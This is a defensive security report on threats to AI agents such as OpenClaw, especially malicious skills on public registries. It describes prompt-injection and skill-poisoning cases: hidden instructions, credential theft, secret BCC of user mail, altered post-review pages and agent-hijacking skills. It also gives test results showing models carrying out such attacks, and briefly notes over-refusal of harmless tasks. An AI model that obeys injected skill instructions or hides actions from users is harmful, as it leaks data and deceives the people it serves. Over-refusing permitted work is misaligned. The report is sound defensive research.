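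The case against the exclusion is that the default settings leave few boundaries to cross. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page with hidden instructions. The agent downloaded and ran a script without asking for approval. The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist for the agent's heartbeat, for the agent to fetch new commands from the attackers' server. The attack did not have to bypass a login, a sandbox or an approval step. The policy also excludes reports that only show commands running on the host while the sandbox is off, and it treats the workspace files as trusted. The maintainers could therefore close a report of this attack even though the attacker controls the computer.

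HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems. OpenClaw has since improved its markers and retired the heartbeat. But the objection to the defaults still holds, because sandboxing is optional and an agent with a single operator still runs commands without asking for approval.

Excluding injection is a workable rule for sorting bug reports, but an operator who copied it into a threat model would leave out the main way strangers can steer the agent. The operator has to put injection back in scope and decide how to limit it. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, likewise advises OpenClaw users to add external controls, such as limits on who can post in the agent's channel or human approval for specific actions.

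### Following a skill through its life

A publisher writes a skill, a registry lists it, an operator installs it, and a model follows it. The publisher may later replace it with a new version. A life-cycle taxonomy sorts threats by these stages, so the analyst can ask who could change the skill at each stage and who would notice. The table arranges the skill threats from OpenClaw's threat model and MITRE's investigation by stage.

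| Stage | What can go wrong | Where OpenClaw's model puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The publisher hides malicious code in the skill | Persistence |
| Review | Disguised code gets past the scanners | Defence evasion |
| Installation | A false download count persuades operators to trust the skill | No separate entry |
| Loading | The skill's text brings hostile instructions into the context | No separate entry |
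| Running | A script reads access keys and sends them out | Collection and exfiltration |
| Updating | An attacker takes over the publisher's account and releases a harmful version | Persistence |
| Removal | Instructions that the skill wrote into memory stay behind | No separate entry |

Sorting by stage makes the gaps easier to see. MITRE's case studies include an example of the installation threat. Researchers planted a test skill on the registry and exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The removal stage matters after an incident, when an operator may delete the skill and assume the problem is gone.

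Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) use a different life cycle for OpenClaw, which follows the agent through initialisation, input, inference, decision and execution. Their framework covers contaminated skills alongside other threats, such as poisoned memory and "intent drift". It suits an analyst who wants to trace an attack through a single run, but following the skill makes it easier to catch a harmful update that a publisher releases between runs. However, a skill taxonomy covers only one route into the agent, and it is of little use for a deployment that installs nothing from unknown publishers.

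### Guidance from governments

On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) released joint guidance on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability.

Cases from earlier in this report show roughly what each category covers. A salary folder open to everyone who can message the agent is a privilege risk. An agent that runs without a sandbox is a design and configuration risk. An agent that pursues its task in a way nobody intended is a behaviour risk, and a fault that spreads between connected agents is a structural risk. If no log shows whose text led to a payment, that is an accountability risk.

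The last three can arise without an attacker, so the categories cover more than ATLAS does. But they are less specific, so an analyst still needs another method to find the actual routes to harm. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), lists comprehensive threat modelling among the guidance's main recommendations, along with limits on agents' access and the use of existing security frameworks.

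Companies and researchers gave NIST similar advice in response to its January request for information. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

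The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an outside reading of the same responses, reports that commenters ranked indirect prompt injection as the top threat and considered defences inside the model insufficient. The most common request, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Large suppliers that already follow those frameworks have a commercial interest in keeping them, but the request is consistent with how the methods above perform. A data-flow diagram still works for an agent once the analyst redraws the model's context as a place where trusted and untrusted text mix.

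### Matching the method to the deployment

For an open deployment, the Rule of Two is a sensible start because it takes a few minutes and does not require the operator to know who might attack. If the agent meets all three conditions, the operator can use ATLAS to find attack techniques to plan for, and a skill life cycle to cover anything from a public registry. A complete data-flow diagram is hard to keep accurate here. The employee with OpenClaw on a work laptop, for example, can add a service or skill the same day the diagram is drawn. The operator should therefore reapply the Rule of Two whenever the agent gains a new skill, tool or account.

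A data-flow diagram with STRIDE suits a closed deployment because the organisation knows the components, controls changes to them and can assign each threat to a named team. For example, an insurer can trace a repair invoice from the claimant's upload to the payment system and decide which step needs a person's approval. The diagram has to include documents written by outsiders, or the insurer will miss the attack route that its access controls don't block. MAESTRO is worth the extra work when separate teams run the model, the data and the monitoring, provided that someone follows each attack across the layers. The OWASP list is more useful at the end, for checking for omissions and finding questions to ask suppliers.

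These pairings are based on the information each method needs, not on a test of which method finds more attacks. An insurer that lets its claims agent install public skills would also need to model the skill life cycle, even if the rest of its system is closed.

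## Threats from the people who publish skills

An operator who installs a public skill lets a stranger's instructions and scripts run with the agent's permissions. Agents are built to follow the skills they load, so a malicious publisher doesn't need to find a flaw in the agent's software.

### From publication to lasting control

Microsoft divides an attack through a skill into five steps: distribution, installation, access to the agent's state, reuse of the agent's credentials, and persistence. Microsoft presents this as a plausible scenario rather than a record of a single incident, but researchers have found real skills that carry out most of the steps.

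To distribute the skill, the attacker uploads it to a registry, then promotes it in community channels or waits for people to find it by searching. A familiar name helps it spread. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a skill named "clawhub", after the registry itself, that was downloaded 7,743 times before it was removed on 3 February. Later that day, a researcher found a renamed copy.

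Either the operator or the agent may start installing a skill, the agent because the skill looks useful for a task. Some set-ups let the agent finish without asking anyone. The skill may contain no malicious program. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. Its SKILL.md told Windows users to download a password-protected ZIP file and run the program inside. Mac users got a disguised script that led to a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

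The attacker's next target is the agent's state, which includes access keys, saved conversations and the files that steer later sessions. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill named rankaj that fetched real weather data but also read the file in which OpenClaw users typically store the keys to their AI services. The skill sent the keys and the weather data together to an outside web address.

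An attacker who steals an agent's keys can use the same online services as the agent. This often looks like the agent's normal work, so an operator is unlikely to notice it without good logs.

An attack usually persists through a changed setting, such as a new scheduled job or a tool that no longer needs approval. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that added a command to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

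Some attackers stop early because they already have what they want. A thief who has emptied a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, has no need to control the agent later. But an operator who finds a malicious skill should assume that the attacker completed all five steps. Deleting the skill doesn't cancel stolen keys or restore changed settings.

### Harmful code and harmful instructions

A publisher can put the attack in a script or in the text that the model reads. VirusTotal found a script attack in better-polymarket, a skill for checking the odds on prediction markets. The main script had more than 460 lines of working code. One function, named as if it were a routine start-up step, opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a live command line on the victim's machine. The function ran before the script processed the agent's request, so even a request for the help text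 triggered it.

A skill can attack users through its instructions alone, without a malicious program. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an email skill that instructed the agent to BCC an attacker on outgoing messages, adding "do NOT ask user permission". The agent itself would leak the user's messages through an ordinary email tool.

Instructions in a skill can also corrupt an agent's answers without stealing anything. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a skill for looking up World Health Organization statistics. The skill's last line, placed after 733 blank lines, told the agent to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the real figure.

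Many skills combine harmful text with malware delivery by using the text to get a program installed. The "Yahoo Finance" skill did this by falsely claiming that the reader had to install a program first. The instruction may target a person, but an agent that can run shell commands may carry it out directly. Researchers can reasonably put such a skill in either category, which is one reason their statistics are hard to compare.

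### The ClawHavoc campaign

Attackers used fake prerequisites on a large scale in ClawHavoc, a campaign against ClawHub that began in late January 2026. The security company Koi, which named the campaign, audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from ClawHavoc. According to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026), the first batch of 28 appeared between 27 and 29 January, and the skills were designed to steal cryptocurrency wallets, passwords and access keys.

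Another security company, Antiy, later counted 1,184 malicious skills, a figure that Guo and colleagues cite. Twelve accounts had published them, and one of those accounts had published 677. In early February, VirusTotal analysed 314 skills from a single account, hightower6eu, and judged them all malicious. The skills claimed to do different things, such as tracking finances and analysing social media, but told users in much the same way to download and run outside code.

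At the time, an attacker needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill, according to the security company Snyk. Banning an account could remove hundreds of malicious skills at once, but its owner could prepare a replacement account in a week or keep several in reserve.

The campaign's malware also returned after the first clean-up. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found an account that published two skills carrying the ClawHavoc payload on 17 May. Both skills were for users of TradingView, a financial charting website.

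These figures count uploads, not victims. A publisher can upload hundreds of near-identical skills that few people install, so the total of 1,184 malicious skills does not show how many thefts succeeded.

### How common malicious skills are

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary more than a hundredfold. The most carefully checked figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community catalogues of skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the text and scripts for 14 warning patterns, such as code that reads access keys, using a language model to help find manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 possibly malicious skills.

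They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake keys and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The catalogues' maintainers later removed or delisted all 157.

Liu and colleagues describe 157 as a lower bound. Each container ran for at most 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed 413 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. The review did not establish how many of those triggers would have done harm. If one in ten would have, the total would be more than three times as high.

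Guo and colleagues studied the behavior of 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. The attack relied on a fake prerequisite in 86.3% of the skills, and 247 targeted cryptocurrency. Two accounts had published 81% of the set.

The way Guo and colleagues collected the skills probably increased this concentration. They started with published reports of malicious skills, searched for others by the same accounts and recovered deleted versions from file histories. This is a good way to find skills that registries have removed, but it favours large, already exposed campaigns. The 86.3% figure describes known attacks, not the share of all skills that are malicious.

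The table compares five measurements that give both a count and a total.

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, reported by Intelligibberish | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two catalogues | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted for scanning | 6,637 | 18.5% |

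The Snyk row comes from *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports figures from ESET, an antivirus company, for the first half of the year. Four of the five measurements come from companies that provide security products or services and so benefit from public concern about malicious skills.

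Two other recent counts of malicious skills are reported without a total number of skills. The software company JFrog detected 969, according to BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks*. The security company Acronis counted more than 575 for OpenClaw, as reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. Such figures can't reliably be added together, because different companies may have counted the same skills.

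The groups' figures differ partly because they sampled different skills. VirusTotal's high share applies to skills that people or services had submitted for scanning, which are not a random sample of any registry. Koi examined ClawHub during a large campaign. Liu and colleagues used different catalogues and took their snapshot in January, when ClawHavoc had barely started.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious also depend on the definition of "malicious". Snyk's researchers found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, about seven times the share they confirmed as malicious. A publisher can leave a password in a script through carelessness. ESET likewise labelled about 25,000 skills suspicious but only about 3,000 malicious. Intent can be hard to judge even after a close look. ESET describes "debugging helper" skills that tried to open reverse shells within the local network,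 as a tester might, but also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and stole login keys.

Copies can make up much of a count of malicious skills. One publisher was behind 85 of the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, but all shared 26 identical lines. Counting them as one attack would reduce the total to 73. Removals can also distort a count, because a snapshot taken after a clean-up misses removed skills that people may already have installed.

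None of these shares measures how many people a malicious skill reached. In August, the security company Zenity (2026) announced that it had found only dozens of malicious skills. But one family of them had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The attackers had cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. Download counts are unreliable, however. Researchers have shown that a publisher can inflate them on ClawHub.

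OpenClaw's own paper, *ClawHub Security Signals* by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports scanner results for 67,453 skills but does not try to estimate how many are malicious. An operator should be just as cautious about copying a percentage into a threat model, because people choose skills by name, popularity or recommendation, and attackers design their skills to be chosen that way. A list of the installed skills and their publishers is more useful than a registry-wide average.

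### What agents do with a poisoned skill

The harm from an installed skill depends partly on whether the agent follows its instructions. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 91 tasks that used a malicious skill and 50 that used a harmless one. In every task, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a report or an edited document. The malicious skills included the attack as part of their normal procedure. Ten of the malicious tasks used real ClawHub skills. For the other 81, the researchers added attacks to popular harmless skills. They used fake credentials and simulated destinations so nothing real could leak.

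The researchers ran some models with only basic tools and then again inside an agent framework, the software that loads skills and manages the model's actions. The table shows the results for Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Successful and blocked attacks don't add up to 91 because some runs never reached the attack or gave no clear result.

| Model | Basic tools: attack succeeded | Basic tools: agent blocked it | Framework | Framework: attack succeeded | Framework: agent blocked it |
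|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 30 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | Claude Code | 72 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked attacks often, and it still carried out more than a third of them in Claude Code. The other three models rarely refused, but many attacks failed for other reasons. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the worst result with basic tools, where 75 of the 91 attacks succeeded.

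A framework can increase both successful and blocked attacks because it helps the agent get further into the skill's procedure. With basic tools, 39 of Sonnet's runs showed no sign of the attack. In Claude Code, the number of such runs fell to zero, so the model had more opportunities both to refuse and to comply. Claude Haiku's increase from 27 successes to 72 is harder to interpret because 56 of its runs with basic tools were inconclusive.

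Agents were most likely to carry out attacks that resembled routine set-up work, such as changing a configuration file or connecting an MCP server. They resisted more often when the attack was an obvious injection or a hidden message. Agents seem to recognise suspicious-looking text more readily than a harmful step that fits the task. Sonnet was also occasionally too cautious, wrongly resisting 5 of the 50 harmless tasks with basic tools, though none in Claude Code.

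Zhuang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the saved instructions and memory of an imaginary solo developer. Successful attacks fell from 33 to 31 and blocks from 56 to 52. The researchers treat this as evidence that a user's set-up changes an agent's security, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The test is weak evidence of how OpenClaw itself handles malicious skills, because OpenClaw worked unreliably with the two models that Zhuang and colleagues paired with it. They also balanced the tasks across 16 kinds of harm, so a success rate in AgentTrap isn't the chance that a typical malicious skill will work. Newer models may behave differently. The results are still a good reason for operators not to rely on the model as the only defence against malicious skills.

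### Old malware or a new kind of attack

VirusTotal regards malicious skills as ordinary malware delivered in a new way, and describes their techniques as "old ideas." Guo and colleagues found nearly the same reverse-shell code in a malicious Python package and in a skill called math-calculator, with only the attacker's address changed. Most of their 703 skills also led to familiar outcomes, such as stolen passwords or an installed trojan.

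The other view is that attacks on an agent's instructions and memory are new. Liu and colleagues classed 16 of their 157 skills as "Agent Hijackers", which try to override the agent's rules but do not download and run outside code. One skill in their study banned the tool that Claude Code uses to ask the user a question. Guo and colleagues found 12 skills, or 1.7% of their set, that tried to change an agent's goals, identity or priorities. Malicious software packages have no equivalent, because package installers don't read a package's documentation and act on it.

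VirusTotal's October figures seem to support the second view much more strongly, but they don't contradict Guo and colleagues' 1.7%, because the two measure different things. VirusTotal found that 62% of its malicious skills had no malicious code and put the attack in plain-language instructions. This category can include a skill like "Yahoo Finance", which uses text to deliver an ordinary trojan. Guo and colleagues' figure covers only skills that target the agent's own behaviour.

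Some of the most striking examples of the new kind may not be criminal. VirusTotal describes a skill named devinism that calls itself "the first AI religion" and adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Its publisher presented it as a harmless demonstration. Another skill, wake-up, told agents to recruit other agents and check a website for new instructions every four hours. VirusTotal thought it was probably an art project or a social experiment. Both skills show that attackers could use the method, but they are weak evidence that criminals prefer it.

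Ordinary malware may be more practical for criminals than injected instructions because, once running, it does not depend on the model's cooperation. Guo and colleagues generated thousands of malicious skills and tested whether they worked in a sandbox with a real coding agent. Of the skills with malicious code, 94.5% passed the test, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on injected instructions. The second figure overstates the attackers' success because it includes cases where the agent noticed the injection and refused.

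Attacks through instructions may also be undercounted. They leave fewer traces than a program that contacts a suspicious server, and the studies mostly include attacks their tools could recognise. VirusTotal found 90 skills that hid their instructions with blank lines, HTML comments or invisible characters, and it calls its counts lower bounds.

The first view better explains most of the known attacks, but a threat model needs to cover both kinds of attack because they require different recovery steps. After a conventional infection, an operator can rebuild the machine and replace the stolen keys. If a skill has also changed the agent's memory, recovering the workspace from a recent backup could restore the attacker's instructions. The operator would have to use a backup from before the installation or read through SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and the memory files before restoring them.

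## What reviewing, scanning and pinning skills can catch

To try to stop malicious skills, a registry or company can check a skill's publisher, scan its files, have a language model read its instructions and run it in isolation. After approving the skill, the registry or company can pin the reviewed version and monitor what it does. The checks before approval share a weakness because they examine the skill at one moment, while an agent may use it months later.

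### Checking the publisher

ClawHub's minimum age for GitHub accounts slows down attackers who create accounts for a single campaign. A company can go further by accepting skills only from named teams or suppliers. According to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), controls on where skills come from and who approves them can plausibly keep malicious skills out.

Checking a skill's publisher is less useful when someone else later takes control of the skill, because the original publisher may have been honest. AIR, which sells security tools for agents, writes in *Plugin4Shell* that attackers could take over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use. It puts the number of affected agents at 134,000.

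### Static scanning

A static scanner searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns without running them. It may look for code that reads access keys or text that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. Scanning takes seconds and works well on copies of known malware, but harmful and protective skills can contain the same patterns.

In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a small audit at the company Workloft. They ran SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It produced 276 findings rated high or critical. They read every one and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate, such as a warning about old skills that read a credentials file directly, and the other 269 were false alarms. Many of these came from documentation, test files and skills that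 quote an attack to warn the agent about it.

Alfred and Bob also planted ten malicious skills, and SkillSpector caught nine when they blocked anything with a high or critical finding. The scanner's default verdict would have let four through. But the stricter rule would also block 41 of the 107 harmless items, so they treat a block as a request for human review.

SkillSpector did much worse on real malicious skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) found that it caught 13 of 65, while a scanner from Cisco caught 10. Workloft's planted skills were probably easier to recognise because each represented a standard attack. The test on real skills also put other scanners at a disadvantage, because the 65 skills came from a set that the paper's own detector or a similar one had flagged. Even so, an operator should not expect a static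 scanner to catch nine in ten malicious skills.

### Review by a language model

A language model can assess what an instruction is for. Etteib and colleagues found a stock-analysis skill that sent every request through a server the attacker controlled. The attack was a single line of configuration and included no malicious program for a scanner to find. A reviewer who understands that line can question why a stock tool needs the server.

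A model can overlook such a line in pages of ordinary documentation, so Etteib and colleagues' detector works in two steps. A small model reads the whole skill while the software measures the model's attention, the weight it gives to each passage. A larger model then judges only the five passages that received the most attention. The method assumes that an injected instruction must attract the agent's attention to work. Of 82 skills confirmed to contain a disguised attack, the larger model caught 37 when it read everything and 68 when it read only the selected passages.

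The researchers ran the detector on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, which cost about $34 in fees for the larger model. Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious and judged 27 harmless. Another 80 were security-testing tools with both legitimate and harmful uses, and 121 remained in dispute.

The detector's reported precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 83%. That figure counts only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 harmless ones. Precision would fall to 47% if all the disputed skills were harmless and rise to 90% if they were all malicious. The two reviewers read each skill in full and still disagreed about a third of them, so even a better detector would leave some uncertainty.

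In a laboratory test, the detector caught only 11 of 21 skills with planted instructions, though it raised no false alarms on 120 harmless ones. Because it judges each skill separately, it may also pass a harmless-looking skill that tells the agent to install a malicious one.

Using several scanners does not always settle doubtful cases. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners in their ClawHub study. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scanners' outputs are not directly comparable, and that the study does not show how each skill fared with all three. Two scanners might both flag a skill without agreeing on the problem, for example if one flags it for malware and the other for broad permissions.

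### Why most alerts are false

False alarms can outnumber real detections even when a scanner is accurate, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed in their collection. A scanner that catches 90% of the 160 malicious skills will find 144. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,840 harmless skills, it will produce 998 false alerts, and only about one alert in eight will be correct.

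The general formula for the share of alerts that are correct is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless skills it flags. The table keeps *s* at 90% and varies the other two. The 38% in the first row is Workloft's 41 out of 107, and the 11.9% in the last column is Koi's figure for ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

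| Harmless skills flagged | False alerts per 100,000 skills, if 0.16% are malicious | Correct alerts, if 0.16% are malicious | Correct alerts, if 11.9% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | About 38,300 | 0.4% | 24% |
| 1% | 998 | 13% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 59% | 99% |

A scanner that is nearly useless on an ordinary day can be very useful during a large campaign, when malicious skills are more common. Workloft's false-alarm rate is probably higher than a registry would see, since its collection included the company's own security tools. But when only 0.16% of skills are malicious, most of a scanner's alerts will be correct only if it flags fewer than about one in 700 harmless skills.

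Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the scanner raises an alert, but the scanner then misses more attacks. Etteib and colleagues made this choice, which helps explain why their detector found only about half the planted instructions. A company that installs a few skills a month can use a more sensitive scanner, because someone can read every flagged skill.

Missed attacks are harder to count than false alarms. Pandey and colleagues read every file in 140 skills that their own system had labelled benign and found no threat. A sample of that size shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2.1% of the skills labelled benign are malicious. That limit is 13 times the share of malicious skills in the example above, so a scanner that caught nothing could get the same result.

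### Running the skill in isolation

A reviewer can also run the skill in a container with fake credentials, as Liu and colleagues did. If a script sends the credentials out, the reviewer has direct evidence, however well the author disguised the code.

But the test covers only what happens during that run. An attack may start later, or the test may leave out the request or file that triggers it. Some attacks produce no suspicious activity. The skill with instructions to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero would look normal unless the reviewer knew the correct figure.

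### When a skill changes after the review

In June 2026, AIR tested whether it could get past these checks by changing something after the review. Its skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed the user about a brand and designed a web page with Stitch, a Google tool. The skill told the agent to follow online instructions for installing Stitch, on a site that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.

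The skill had no malicious code, and every scanner AIR tried marked it as safe, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's (Constantin, 2026). AIR then changed the page that the skill linked to. Agents that followed the new instructions only sent AIR the user's email address. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR promoted the skill through a popular marketplace and an Instagram advertisement, and that GitHub stars and open-source reputation did not indicate a problem either.

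AIR says that, by the company's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examined the skill file, which was still on GitHub in September, and confirmed how the attack worked, but the file doesn't show how many agents used it.

Many skills tell an agent to follow instructions on an outside page. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR found more than 17,800 public add-ons that draw instructions from unverified outside sources, with 6.7 million installations in total. Most are probably harmless, so a scanner that flagged every such skill would also produce many false alerts. A reviewer could instead have compared the address with Google's real one. Copying the documentation into the skill is also safer, because later changes to the page then have no effect, but someone has to keep the copy current.

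Criminals have also used a delayed attack, but they changed the skills themselves. In August, Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar, the attackers first published harmless lookalikes of existing skills. Once the copies had a good number of downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them out. A scan on the day of publication would not have found these instructions.

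One family of these skills accounted for the 1.7 million downloads mentioned earlier. The figure counts installations, so it does not show how many people used the skills or lost credentials. Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, which it believes attackers were keeping for later.

### What pinning protects

Pinning ties an installed component to one reviewed version. For plugins, which can bundle several skills with other components, a marketplace can record a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of the plugin's files. Any change to the files produces a different hash. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin, a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment. One malicious change can therefore reach everyone who installs the unpinned plugin afterwards.

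Pinning the skill to its harmless early version would have protected users from the later changes in Zenity's case. It would not have stopped AIR's experiment, because the skill file stayed the same and only the linked page changed. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version, so a company that pins its skills needs a routine for updating them.

The agent also has to enforce the pin. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

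Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a harmless installed plugin with a malicious one without the user doing anything. The attacker could be the plugin's publisher, someone with a stolen maintainer account or the new owner of the plugin's repository.

Companies that reviewed and pinned their plugins were also exposed, because the agent could then install something else. A marketplace could block only some forms of the attack, so only the agents' developers could fix it fully. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix takes one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ.

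AIR told the four companies in June. The table shows how AIR's account compared with the vendors' public pages on 27 September, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

| Agent | Fix | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes the new check |
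| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No listed change adds the check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An operator who installs updates only after a security notice could easily have missed the two fixes. Checking the version number is safer.

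### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a set of files and that nobody has changed them since. An operator who requires the original publisher's signature can reject a replacement from someone who has taken over the repository but doesn't have the key. As with a pin, the agent has to check the signature against the files it installs.

A signature doesn't show that a skill is safe, because a publisher can sign a skill that is malicious or contains a serious mistake. If AIR had signed its landing-page skill, the signature would have remained valid throughout the experiment. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that an agent's runtime should treat even a signed skill as untrusted until someone has verified its behaviour.

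### Harmless skills with too much authority

A skill written in good faith can pass all these checks and still make someone else's attack more damaging. The OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10, a more specialised companion to the list of agent risks described earlier, includes skills with more permissions than they need as well as malicious ones.

Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. They found evidence that half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could reach credentials. These figures are based on the skills' files, so they don't show how often agents do these things. The sample also left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used.

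Installing a skill lets its author influence how the agent uses the access it already has to the machine, without adding new access. For example, a well-meant skill might tell the agent to read a whole credentials file when it needs only one key. All the keys then enter the agent's context, and a prompt injection on the next web page it reads could try to make the agent send them out.

The skill format has an optional permissions field that lists tools the skill's author wants approved in advance, but the field doesn't limit what the skill can do. In at least one major agent, it turns off confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves the others available. A harmless skill that lists the shell could therefore remove the prompt that would have stopped an injected command.

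The field is also an unreliable guide to what a skill can do. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, 770 listed tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. On ClawHub, 88% of the lists were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp. A reviewer has to work out a skill's permissions from its files and then restrict the agent to what the task needs.

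### Monitoring after installation

Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills that Zenity had identified, but this did not delete the copies on users' machines. Each operator had to find and remove those, which is difficult without a list of what is installed where.

Regular rescanning can catch a skill that has changed since the first review. Workloft repeats its scan every night and sends alerts only for findings that nobody has reviewed, so the 269 known false alarms don't trigger new alerts. But a scan of local files cannot detect a change to a linked web page. To catch the effects of such a change, the operator has to monitor the agent for unexpected actions, such as contacting an unfamiliar site or installing software during a design task.

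The agent can also ask a person before it does anything irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment. Metere warns that people who face too many of these requests start approving them without reading. He proposes that the agent ask less often the more thoroughly someone has checked the skill. An unverified skill would need approval for every irreversible action. Once a trusted reviewer had vouched for a list of permitted actions, the agent would ask only about actions outside it. For skills that had also passed adversarial testing, an automatic check would end the session if the agent's actions did not match the approved ones in the log.

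Metere's company, Enclawed, develops software of this kind, and his paper only sketches how to test the scheme. An approved list can also be too broad. If it lets the agent install software, the agent could follow a changed installation page like AIR's without asking anyone. To investigate afterwards, the operator would need a log of the page's text as well as its address, because the attacker could have restored the harmless version by then.

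## Threats from unknown users, outside content and other agents

An agent can read hostile text every day even if its operator installs no public skills. The text may come from a person who messages the agent, from content the agent fetches, or from another agent. These sources differ in the access an attacker needs and in what the operator can find out about the sender.

### Where hostile text comes from

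An attacker needs an account on a channel that the gateway accepts to message an agent directly. Because the agent replies, the attacker can reword a refused request or build trust over many messages. The operator can see which account sent a message and block that account. But an account doesn't prove who is using it, and its display name may be false.

An attacker can reach an agent without the operator's approval by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a product review or a comment in a code repository. The attacker often gets no reply, which makes the attack harder to refine. The operator knows where the agent found the text but may not know who wrote it, because a page on a reputable website can include text from advertisers and hundreds of commenters.

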